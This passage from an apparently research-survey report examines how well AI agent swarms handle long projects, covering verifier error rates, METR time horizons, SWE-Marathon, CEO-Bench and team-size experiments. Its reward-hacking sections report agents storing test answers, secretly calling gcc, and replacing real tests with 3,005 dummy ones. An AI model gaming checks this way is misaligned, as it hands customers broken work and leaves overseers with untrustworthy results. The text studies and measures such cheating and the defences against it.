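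The 84% is based on a constant failure rate, which probably overstates success on short tasks. On the flatter of the two curves discussed earlier (κ = 0.6), an agent with the same horizon gets a four-hour piece right only 74% of the time. With a perfect check and three tries per piece, the whole project would then have a 49% chance of success, and a fourth try would raise that to 83%.

The calculation also assumes that correct pieces fit together, which is perhaps its least realistic assumption. Forty pieces form 780 pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, the chance of no conflicts is 46%, and the chance of success with the perfect check drops from 85% to 39%. The incompatible duplicates in Cursor's swarms were conflicts of this kind, and checking each piece separately would have missed them.

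Finally, the calculation ignores the time that checks take. The 40 pieces need about 47 checks in all. At one minute each, they take less than an hour. If a senior reviewer spends four hours on each, they take about 190 hours, longer than a skilled person would need for the whole project.

### When right answers are rare

A check that works well on routine tasks can accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones. Suppose that only 1% of attempts at a problem are right, and that the check passes 99% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Among 10,000 attempts, 99 of the 100 right ones pass, and so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The swarm therefore accepts 297 results, and only a third of them are right.

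If the same check were applied to the four-hour pieces, where 84% of attempts are right, more than 99% of the accepted pieces would be correct. On the hard problem, the check would have to pass no more than about one wrong answer in 900 for nine in ten accepted results to be right. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted results that are right from 33% to 96%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's.

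In science, the check is often a statistical test. The usual 5% threshold lets through one false hypothesis in twenty. If a swarm tests thousands of hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and the test detects 80% of the true ones, only about 14% of its positive findings will be true. Swarms make this old problem worse because they can produce and test so many hypotheses.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that if a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, making more attempts does not reduce the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. This limits accuracy, however much computing is used. The paper tested the argument on short programming problems by running solutions that had passed the standard tests against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, and some of these models could not match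 a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

The analysis also included a penalty for every wrong solution that passed the check, such as a hidden bug in released software. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that passes late is more likely to be wrong. The models tested are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on which model makes the attempts.

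Proof checkers are the main exception, because they do not accept wrong proofs. If they reject a correct one, the swarm can try again. That is why the swarm in the second Fermat run could reasonably attempt a theorem with an estimated chance of success below 1%. With an ordinary check, an apparent success at those odds would have deserved considerable suspicion.

Many problems have no check, so a model has to choose among several attempts. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 155 difficult academic questions in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. GLM-4.7-Flash was right 25% of the time with one attempt, and with eight attempts, at least one was right for 51% of the questions. Majority voting picked the right answer for only 26%. An agent that could search the full records of all eight attempts reached 37%, a little under half of the possible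 gain over a single attempt. Across all the tasks in the study, this agent added less than 6% to the cost of the attempts. Voting does not work on long reports, because no two are the same.

### Reward hacking

The wrong answers discussed so far passed by accident. But an agent that can see a check, or learn how it behaves, may try to pass it without doing the intended work. Passing it this way is called reward hacking.

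Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme case from SpecBench. One agent had to write a compiler and produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test programs and returned stored answers. It could pass the visible tests without being able to compile anything new. A subtler case is a program in which each feature works in its own test but does not share information with the others. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as

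Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that does everything in the specification would score the same on both.

This definition is broad, because a positive Δ could come from a program that cheats or from an honest one with bugs that the visible tests miss. Either way, the customer gets a program that passes its tests and then fails in use. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because more visible tests would help an honest agent find its bugs but would give a cheating agent more answers to store.

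Reward hacking connects the two uses of verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses, and may carry that behaviour into later projects. Swarms could add to the problem, because a swarm that makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one may select the attempt that exploits the check best. On a shared message board, a shortcut that one agent finds is available to all the others.

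The usual defence is a held-out test, which the agents cannot see while they work. In a real project, this works properly only once. When the test reveals a fault, the customer wants the swarm to fix it, so the agents have to learn something about what the test contains. After enough rounds of repair, they know much of what it contains.

Desai and colleagues accepted a task only if a human-written solution passed its checks and an agent that did nothing failed them. They also had an agent look for ways to cheat, and revised the task when it found one. Some tasks compare the program's output with that of an existing program, and others include audits for forbidden shortcuts. For some products with a user interface, another agent operates the finished program, and the final score is the lower of that agent's score and the score from the automatic tests. The checks caught every attempt at cheating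 that the researchers identified, though the researchers could not count attempts that left no trace. Building such checks for a single customer's project would be expensive.

### Work without a single right answer

For much professional work, nobody can write a test suite or an answer key. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared financial models that different professional analysts had built for the same company, grading them against one another. The median score was 0.33, so a competent analyst would usually fail if another analyst's model were the answer key.

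Lu and colleagues therefore split the grading into fixed checks, numerical rules and judgements against a rubric, a list of grading criteria written by experts. A program can confirm that a balance sheet balances but can't settle whether 6% is a sensible growth rate for the company. Agents did worst where checking is hardest. They were far better at building the financial model than at working out the company-specific assumptions that determine its value.

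A good rubric takes a lot of work. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, the average rubric has 150 criteria, and bankers spent hundreds of hours writing and refining them. This is preparation in Wei's sense, and it is worthwhile for a benchmark that will grade many models on the same task. A team working on one acquisition would use its rubric once, and might save time by reviewing the analysis directly instead.

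Models often apply the rubrics too, because expert time is scarce. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) provides the best evidence here on how consistently they do it. An AI system wrote 17 banking presentations, four of them for mergers and other advisory work, and eight models from six families graded them out of 100 with the same rubric. A judge from the Claude family had reported faults after each round of development, and the developers had used these reports to improve the system. All eight judges gave the later version a higher average score than the first. Five of the families had played no part in the development, so the improvement probably went beyond meeting one judge's preferences.

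The judges agreed much less about how good the final presentations were. Claude Sonnet gave them an average of 75.5 and Qwen3.8-27B gave them 93.4. Qwen3.8-27B had also written them, so it may have favoured its own work, although Gemini 3.8 Flash scored them almost as high. Three judges rated 9 or 10 of the 17 as ready to send to a client unchanged, while three others rated none as ready. In the first round, when quality varied widely, differences between presentations accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. By the later round they accounted for 14%, and differences between judges accounted for 59%.

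Individual judges were also inconsistent. When Claude Opus graded identical presentations twice, its scores varied enough that a single presentation's score had to change by about 8 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. Claude Sonnet gave one set an average grade of 86.8, then 73.8 five days later, and the researchers could not identify the cause. They also had no human grades for comparison, so the study measures only whether the judges agree with themselves and one another, which doesn't rule out errors they all share.

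Averaging several judges' scores solves part of the problem. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a panel of five reached 0.72 for ranking the presentations but only 0.45 for the scores. A swarm could reasonably use such a panel to choose the better of two drafts, especially if one is clearly weak, but the panel would be a poor guide to whether the chosen draft is good enough to send.

The judges also need to differ from the agents they grade. In *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), a benchmark based on SpaceX's stock market filing, the top-scoring model, GLM-5.2, came from the same family as the judge, GLM-5.1. The paper advises caution about this result, and a human expert reviews each rubric because models from one family might overlook the same things. Agents that debate each other still need an outside check. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses how sound checks on small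 steps can keep a long chain of work almost free of errors, but its main results do not cover debate, where an agent can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

### The three test cases compared

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and they describe typical projects. A software project with no specification would rate much lower than one with a reference implementation. Open science varies most, because repeating a published analysis is a different task from choosing a hypothesis and running a new experiment. In merger analysis the arithmetic is easy to check, but most of the work's value lies in the assumptions and the final recommendation.

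| Condition | Software development | Open science | Merger analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is right | High with a reference implementation or full specification | High for repeating an analysis, low for choosing a hypothesis | Low: competent analysts differ widely |
| Fast checks | High: tests usually run in seconds to hours | Mixed: rerunning code is quick, a new experiment may take months | High for arithmetic, low for assumptions |
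| Many checks at once | High | High for computation, low for laboratory work | Low with expert reviewers, high with model judges |
| Low noise | Medium: tests miss combinations of features | Medium: false positives multiply with the number of hypotheses | Low: model judges disagree about finished work |
| Ability to rank solutions | High for speed and tests passed, lower for design | Medium: accuracy of predictions is easy to rank, importance is not | Medium: rubrics separate weak drafts from good ones |
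| Separate checks on pieces | High once the connections between pieces are fixed | Medium: data, code and statistics allow separate checks | Medium: a risk may appear only when facts are put together |
| Check of the whole | Medium to high: tests can run the finished program | Medium: another team can repeat the study | Low: the outcome may take years or never become known |
| Checks cheaper than the work | High once the tests exist | High for rerunning code, low for repeating experiments | Low to medium: experts must review the judgements |
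| Resistance to gaming | Medium: good with hidden tests, poor without | Medium: good with new data, poor if agents choose among many analyses | Low: a polished report may hide weak assumptions |

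## Benchmarks built from tasks of days to months

Benchmarks of long tasks mostly use software work, which is easy to check. METR estimates time horizons from many separate tasks, whereas SWE-Marathon, MirrorCode and FrontierSWE consist of whole software projects. CEO-Bench simulates a company.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has more than a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR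 has no reliable measurements, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality tests.

An agent then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. METR searches the runs for reward hacking by hand, with keywords and with language models, and human reviewers decide whether to change a score. METR then fits the success curve given in the first section. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

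The people who set these times are new to the work, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks. This fits the earlier warning that copies of one model tend to fail in the same places.

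METR also counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This definition leaves out much of the work that suits swarms best. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

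### The latest readings

The later version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide, and GPT-5's estimate rose from 137 minutes to 214. METR has since estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Mythos estimate, added in May 2026, was still the newest on METR's list in early September.

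If METR's rough ratio of five to one between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours. That is less than a tenth of the length of the shortest ultra long task.

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One limitation is the data on human completion times. According to a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, testers in the original study had to stop after eight hours. The other is that once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

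Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours each and nothing longer. With the curve used earlier (β = 0.86), an agent with a 32-hour horizon would solve 6.4 of the ten on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would solve 7.7. Solving one more task could therefore nearly double the estimated horizon. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that, given the logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend.

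Cheating makes long time horizons even harder to measure. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated. At the lower figure, the model would have less than even odds of completing most ultra long tasks, while at the higher one it would have at least even odds of completing a project of nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider these figures robust.

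### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon tests such projects directly instead of extrapolating a trend. Eight of its 20 tasks involve rebuilding existing software, often in another programming language. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, in Rust; the reference version has about 216,000 lines. Five tasks involve copying commercial products such as Slack and Excel, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems. The people who wrote the tasks estimated that they would take 40 to 400 expert hours. These estimates are less certain than METR's times, which were measured.

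Desai and colleagues give agents between two and ten hours, depending on the task, without telling them the limit. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness. Some used commercial products such as Claude Code, and others used Terminus 2, a common open-source harness. Each combination attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, solved 26% of its attempts, as Desai and colleagues reported at a conference. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 12% at a much lower cost.

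The C compiler task shows how demanding the scoring is. The agent has to write a compiler in Rust that covers every stage from reading the source text to generating machine instructions. It may use the existing compiler gcc to assemble and link the output, but not to compile C. While it works, the agent can use three test suites with about 780 tests in all. The verifier then adds a fourth suite that the agent has never seen. It compares the new compiler with gcc on about 900 programs, and a single mismatch fails the attempt.

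The verifier also checks that the submission really is a compiler by recording which other programs it starts. One Gemini agent wrote a Rust program that secretly called gcc. Its outputs matched, so it would have passed a simple comparison, but the verifier detected the call and scored the attempt zero.

Claude Opus 4.7 came much closer without cheating. In one attempt, its compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests near the end of its time. It submitted the compiler as final, and the attempt counted as a complete failure. A customer might have been happy to pay for that compiler and have someone fix the last two faults. The success rate therefore understates how much usable work the agents produced. Partial scores would reflect more of this work, but an agent that cheats can also get a high partial score.

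One Slack clone passed all its server and protocol checks, but the browser-testing agent found that users could not get past the registration window.

### Why the attempts failed

Desai and colleagues emphasise weak self-checking, agents declaring a task infeasible, and agents stopping early in their summary. Their detailed count, in which GPT-5.5 assigned each of 526 failures to one main cause, looks rather different. The table shows this count, with the C compiler alone in the last column.

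| Main cause | All 526 failures | 70 compiler failures |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted code that did not work | 42% | 21% |
| Ran out of time | 31% | 43% |
| Reward hacking | 15% | 27% |
| Stopped early | 8% | 6% |
| Tested the work inadequately | 4% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 labelled early stopping and inadequate testing as the main cause of only about 12% of failures. It also found signs of weak checking in nearly every failure, so the two accounts are compatible. Because these signs are so common, they do little to explain why one attempt failed and another succeeded. The analysis covers only half of the tasks, and nobody compared GPT-5.5's labels with another model's.

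One run that illustrates these causes involved extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. The agent wrote its own test procedure, saw 34,212 tests pass and none fail, and submitted with full confidence. The official tests included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, but the agent's procedure had let them through.

An agent working on Kubernetes decided after about 25 steps that completing the task honestly was infeasible. It gave up and wrote code to erase the real tests during grading and insert 3,005 dummy ones, enough to exceed the pass mark of 3,000. The verifier detected the tampering.

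Longer attempts also succeeded less often. Among attempts at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. On Terminus 2, agents sometimes had to summarise their context to make room for more work. None of the 71 scored attempts with such a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of those without one. These results are only weak evidence that crowded or condensed contexts cause agents to lose track, because an agent that is already struggling will work longer and fill more of its context.

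Some of the extra work was wasted. With the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of the agent's actions exactly repeated an earlier action, and one agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Terminus 2 also accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers examined for repetition. Claude Code repeated only 4% of its actions, so a better harness may prevent much of the repetition.

### How often agents cheated

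To measure reward hacking, the researchers examined every run with a language model's help and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken at least one step towards cheating, such as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the verifier.

By this measure, agents attempted to cheat in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs and submitted a cheat in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted cheats passed. If the verifier had accepted them all, the average success rate would have been ten percentage points higher, on a benchmark where the best combination reached only 26%.

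GPT-5.5 submitted cheats in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Reward hacking also varied by harness, making up 57% of GPT-5.5's analysed failures on Terminus 2 but 24% in Codex. A cheating attempt used 5% to 45% as many tokens as an honest attempt at the same task. An agent under pressure to use few tokens therefore has an incentive to cheat, unless the verifier makes cheating at least as much work as doing the task.

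The rates are lower bounds, because some cheating leaves no trace. They also come from an unusually well-protected benchmark, whose makers repaired 12 exploits before release. Desai and colleagues cite another study that found exploitable verifiers in more than 15% of the tasks in five similar benchmarks. High scores on such benchmarks may partly result from undetected cheating.

### Scores of newer models

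Later results are considerably higher, but most come from companies testing their own models against competitors. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published scores in July 2026 in *Kimi K3*, its announcement of the model. *GLM-5.3*, the release page for a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, uses the benchmark's revised version 1.1.

| SWE-Marathon score | Desai and colleagues | Moonshot AI | *GLM-5.3* (version 1.1) |
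|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 14% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 40% | |
| GLM-5.2 | | 13% | 19.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 35% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 39% | |
| Kimi K3 | | 42% | |
| GLM-5.3 | | | 42.5% |

Z.ai's comparison also includes scores of about 48% for competing models. Within a few months, the best agents appear to have gone from succeeding in about a quarter of their attempts to nearly half. Part of this increase comes from differences in test setup. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points higher in Moonshot AI's table than in the original experiment, although both used Claude Code. Moonshot AI set the models to their maximum reasoning effort, which may explain some of the gap.

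Each of the 20 tasks is worth five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Moonshot AI's figures do not show, for example, that Claude Opus 4.8 is better at long projects than Claude Fable 5. The rise from 13% or 14% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to around 40% for the newer models is too large to dismiss, even if the exact figures are uncertain.

### MirrorCode and FrontierSWE

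In April 2026, Adamczewski, Rein and colleagues introduced Epoch AI's MirrorCode, with the more optimistic subtitle "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". In each of its 24 tasks, an agent writes a program from scratch that must produce exactly the same output as an existing one. The agent can therefore resolve many doubts about what to build by checking known outputs.

MirrorCode's claim is compatible with low scores on SWE-Marathon, because its title refers only to some weeks-long tasks, and a score of 26% on SWE-Marathon also means that an agent can complete some of that benchmark's tasks. But SWE-Marathon includes products that users must find usable, and machine-learning projects in which the agent must reach a target without any existing output to show it how. According to Desai and colleagues, MirrorCode relies on a single kind of check and has no dedicated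 defence against reward hacking.

FrontierSWE, also released in April 2026 by the company Proximal Labs, has 17 tasks in which agents build software, make existing programs faster or carry out research projects. Unlike the agents in SWE-Marathon, these agents know how much time they have. Some of them tried to evade the verifier or retrieve the original solution.

FrontierSWE's main published figure is a "dominance" score, which ranks the systems against one another. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* lists Claude Fable 5 first with 88% and GLM-5.3 second with 78%. These percentages are not the share of projects each system completes, and a system could rank first with work that no customer would accept. The score is useful for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether to give any of them a project that takes weeks.

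### A simulated company

Agents in the software benchmarks can usually run a test and learn within minutes whether a change worked. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) removes this advantage. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the simulation stops.

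In each simulated week the agent can take any number of actions. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can write programs to analyse the company's database. The market contains 26 groups of customers, each with its own preferences about price and quality. The agent has to infer these preferences, and how satisfied the customers are, from cancellations, complaints, sales figures and simulated social media.

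Decisions take effect at different times. Advertising costs money immediately, but the resulting subscription revenue arrives over later billing periods. Research takes days or weeks. Poor support might save money this month but damage the company's reputation later, which reduces the number of new customers. Competitors also improve their products, and they catch up faster when NovaMind invests in general improvements than when it develops features for one group. A strategy that worked for the first 100 days may therefore fail between days 201 and 300.

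Most models went bankrupt before the end. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in the best of their three runs, and even they did not make a profit consistently. All the models did worse than a program that followed fixed rules and used no language model. The rules may have drawn on knowledge of how the simulator works, so the program may not be a fair stand-in for an ordinary manager. Still, its better results suggest that the agents' sophisticated analysis often failed to produce good decisions.

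The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 explored many options early and built a large customer base, but became passive once it had a comfortable amount of cash. It later lost all its customers. Claude Fable 5 had fewer customers, but it kept adjusting its strategy and retained them to the end.

CEO-Bench has an exact check of the whole but gives the agent almost no reliable check on its individual decisions. In software, these two kinds of check, described in the previous section, often go together. The final score is exact because Chen and colleagues use fixed rules rather than a language model to determine nearly all outcomes, so an agent cannot raise its cash balance by persuasion. This precision helps researchers compare models, but it doesn't help an agent avoid building on its own mistakes. For example, the agent cannot redo the third month after learning in the ninth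 that its prices were wrong.

The 500 days are simulated time, not human working time. An agent decides week by week, so it has about 71 rounds of decisions. The benchmark's length in working hours depends on how long a human manager would need for each round, which might be a few minutes or a few hours. The results are better evidence of how agents handle delayed feedback than of how they handle projects that require 500 days of work.

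### From benchmarks to real projects

Success on SWE-Marathon or MirrorCode shows that an agent can complete a large project when someone has specified the result and built a way to grade it. In many real projects, those two steps are much of the work. A customer may see the first version of an accounting program and realise that it needs a different approval process, or two departments may want incompatible things. These benchmarks have no client who changes the requirements halfway through. CEO-Bench has a changing market, but its goal stays fixed.

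Existing evidence suggests that these omissions favour the agents. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. For work that nobody can grade without a lot of effort, such as a choice of research question or a judgement about what a company is worth, a benchmark of this kind gives no success rate.

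The implications for swarms are harder to judge, because most of these tests measure one agent in one product. METR and SWE-Marathon also favour tasks that are hard to divide into small independent parts, which may hide some of a swarm's advantage. The table of failures roughly shows where extra agents could help. Ten agents with a parallel exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 would do three to five times as much work within the same time limit, so they might finish some of the 31% of failed attempts that ran out of time. They would help less with the 42% in which the agent submitted code that did not work, unless some of them tested the others' code.

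## Experiments that vary the number and organisation of agents

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly tested one agent at a time. Researchers measure what more agents add by keeping the model and the task the same and changing the size of the group or the way its members work together. A larger group also uses more computing, so the meaning of each result depends on whether the researchers held elapsed time, total agent time or money equal.

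### From 1 to 1,024 agents in six hours

Zhan and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes with Agensh, the self-organised Microsoft swarm described in the first section. The agents had to rebuild programs from ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 such tasks without internet access. The study used the five on which leading models had scored worst: the video converter FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the code indexer ctags, pandoc and PHP. The originals have between 104,000 and 2.8 million lines of code. All agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and every group had six hours.

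| Agents | Mean score on five programs | Score on pandoc | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% | 6 hours |
| 8 | 20.7% | | 48 hours |
| 32 | 26.5% | | 188 hours |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% | 700 hours |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% | 4,840 hours |

The score is the share of hidden tests that the final program passed. The last column is an estimate from the launch schedule, in which one agent started every 30 seconds for the first hour and every three seconds after that.

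Scores rose with each increase in the number of agents, but by much less than total agent time. Together, the 128 agents worked more than a hundred times as many hours as the single agent and passed about one and a half times as many tests. On pandoc, going from 128 agents to 1,024 took seven times the agent time and raised the score by four percentage points. The largest swarm still failed nearly half of pandoc's tests.

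Only elapsed time was equal in this experiment. A single agent rarely keeps going for six hours, so the harness prompted it to look for more work whenever it tried to stop. The comparison is fair for a customer with a six-hour deadline, but it doesn't measure what one agent could do in 700 hours, or how good the best of 128 separate attempts would have been.

Zhan and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, so the 1.4-point gap between one agent and eight could easily be chance. The rise in score from one agent to 128 is more credible, because scores generally went up with the number of agents across the five programs.

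The experiment also gives a rough idea of how speed changes with the number of agents. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by the 60-minute one and 8 agents by the 90-minute one. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.4, a little below Ord's range. But only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the 30-minute checkpoint, and counting just those gives a λ of 0.55.

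All the agents had the same prompt, yet the larger groups worked together in more elaborate ways. With 8 agents, workers on gromacs agreed on an interface and each wrote modules to fit it. With 32, several agents approved a change to PHP, then withdrew their approval after another agent found a counterexample, until the author had fixed the problem. With 128, agents chose reviewers for their experience with that part of the code. With 1,024, some agents came to specialise in integration. A worker with code to merge would contact several of these integrators, take the first to reply and cancel the other requests. These are individual examples from the records, so we don't know how typical they were.

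Small teams also help on ProgramBench. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on average over three runs when a lead agent could start four or five workers than when a single agent worked alone. The gains were largest on the easy tasks, but the teams cost more and took longer. A team saves time only if its members do work that the single agent would have done. These teams made at least twice as many tool calls as the single agent, so much of their work was probably extra.

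### Can fewer agents catch up?

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that large teams mainly save time. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card (the safety and capability report released with it) shows the biggest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller ones after that. With two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

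*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, suggests the opposite. It compared teams of three to five agents with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. The team members had no assigned roles and no manager, but they shared a log of findings and a table of scores. Each agent was prompted to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better.

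| Task | Model | Best separate agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games solved, 3 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Unfamiliar games solved, 5 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing score, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing score, up to 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Size of image classifier, 96 hours (smaller is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

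The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the rules by playing. It would take about 33 separate agents to match the success rate of a team of five. On the game LP85, none of 64 single attempts reached the end, but 13 of 20 teams did. LP85 is the task mentioned in the theory section that only a team completed, and it comes from this study, not from the Agensh experiments. When Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had, it never cleared any level of LP85 in more than 10% of trials.

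The packing task shows how a team can get further than a single agent. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description in the log, wrote a faster version and extended it to try every orientation of each piece. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's edges. The researchers gave both setups equal total agent time by running 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each.

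Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from a few games, and the teams of five never finished 21 of the 25 games. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse than the single agent. The researchers note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so a better model helped far more than five copies of a weaker one. Two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where an agent often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better.

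The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues tested three to five agents, within the range where Anthropic also found the largest gains. The smaller teams that caught up in Anthropic's tests had 10 or 30 agents rather than one. A few communicating agents may therefore reach results that one agent would not, while adding another ninety mostly saves time.

The tasks may also explain part of the difference. On the packing problem, a single good idea raises the score, a scorer confirms it within minutes, and every member can build on it. Park and colleagues believe that teams need this kind of feedback and enough computing power for each member to explore. A team whose members cannot tell good ideas from bad may drop a strong solution for a weaker one.

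### One large team or several small ones

If ten agents bring most of the benefit, a customer who can afford a hundred could instead run ten separate teams of ten and keep the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, including geophysics, formal proofs and code for graphics processors. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours and could call a scorer at any time.

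Ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest gain was on writing a mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on all four.

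A short calculation explains why several small teams can win. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of a hundred should therefore score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams lose a little from having fewer attempts, but gain much more from a higher average. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck and has to win on its average alone.

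The predicted advantage on this task was 13%, and the measured one was 17%. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It works poorly when many attempts fail completely or reach the maximum score.

On the same task, adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent twice as long. A single agent scored 52.0 on average after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time as one agent working for 12, scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for 6. This supports the view that single agents get stuck, although the researchers varied the working time on only this task.

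The evidence against very large teams is weaker. Wang and colleagues ran each team size above ten agents only one to five times. In the teams of 64 and 100, the index of the shared forum listed only the newest and unread posts, so some useful findings may have been hard to locate. The tasks also differ from those in the Agensh study. A copy of pandoc has many features that separate agents can build, whereas agents on an optimisation task all improve the same solution. In one of Wang and colleagues' teams, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads progress quickly in a small team, but in a team of 100 it may leave no agents exploring other solutions.

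A team of agents can outperform a single agent even when both spend the same amount. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent made a piece of AI software run 1.65 times as fast for $300, while a team using the same model made it run 2.13 times as fast for the same money. On a second task, the two were about level at $200, which was all the single agent had spent by the 20-hour deadline. By then the team had spent $509 and had the faster program on every workload.

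For small problems, separate attempts can be the better choice. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested agents that plan routes for robots that must not collide. On a small map, three agents working separately typically needed about four and a half minutes until one of them had a good plan, while a team of three needed seven minutes. When the researchers added a second floor, the single agent struggled with the size of the task, and the team's time increased less than the single agent's.

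### Eighty agents build a game

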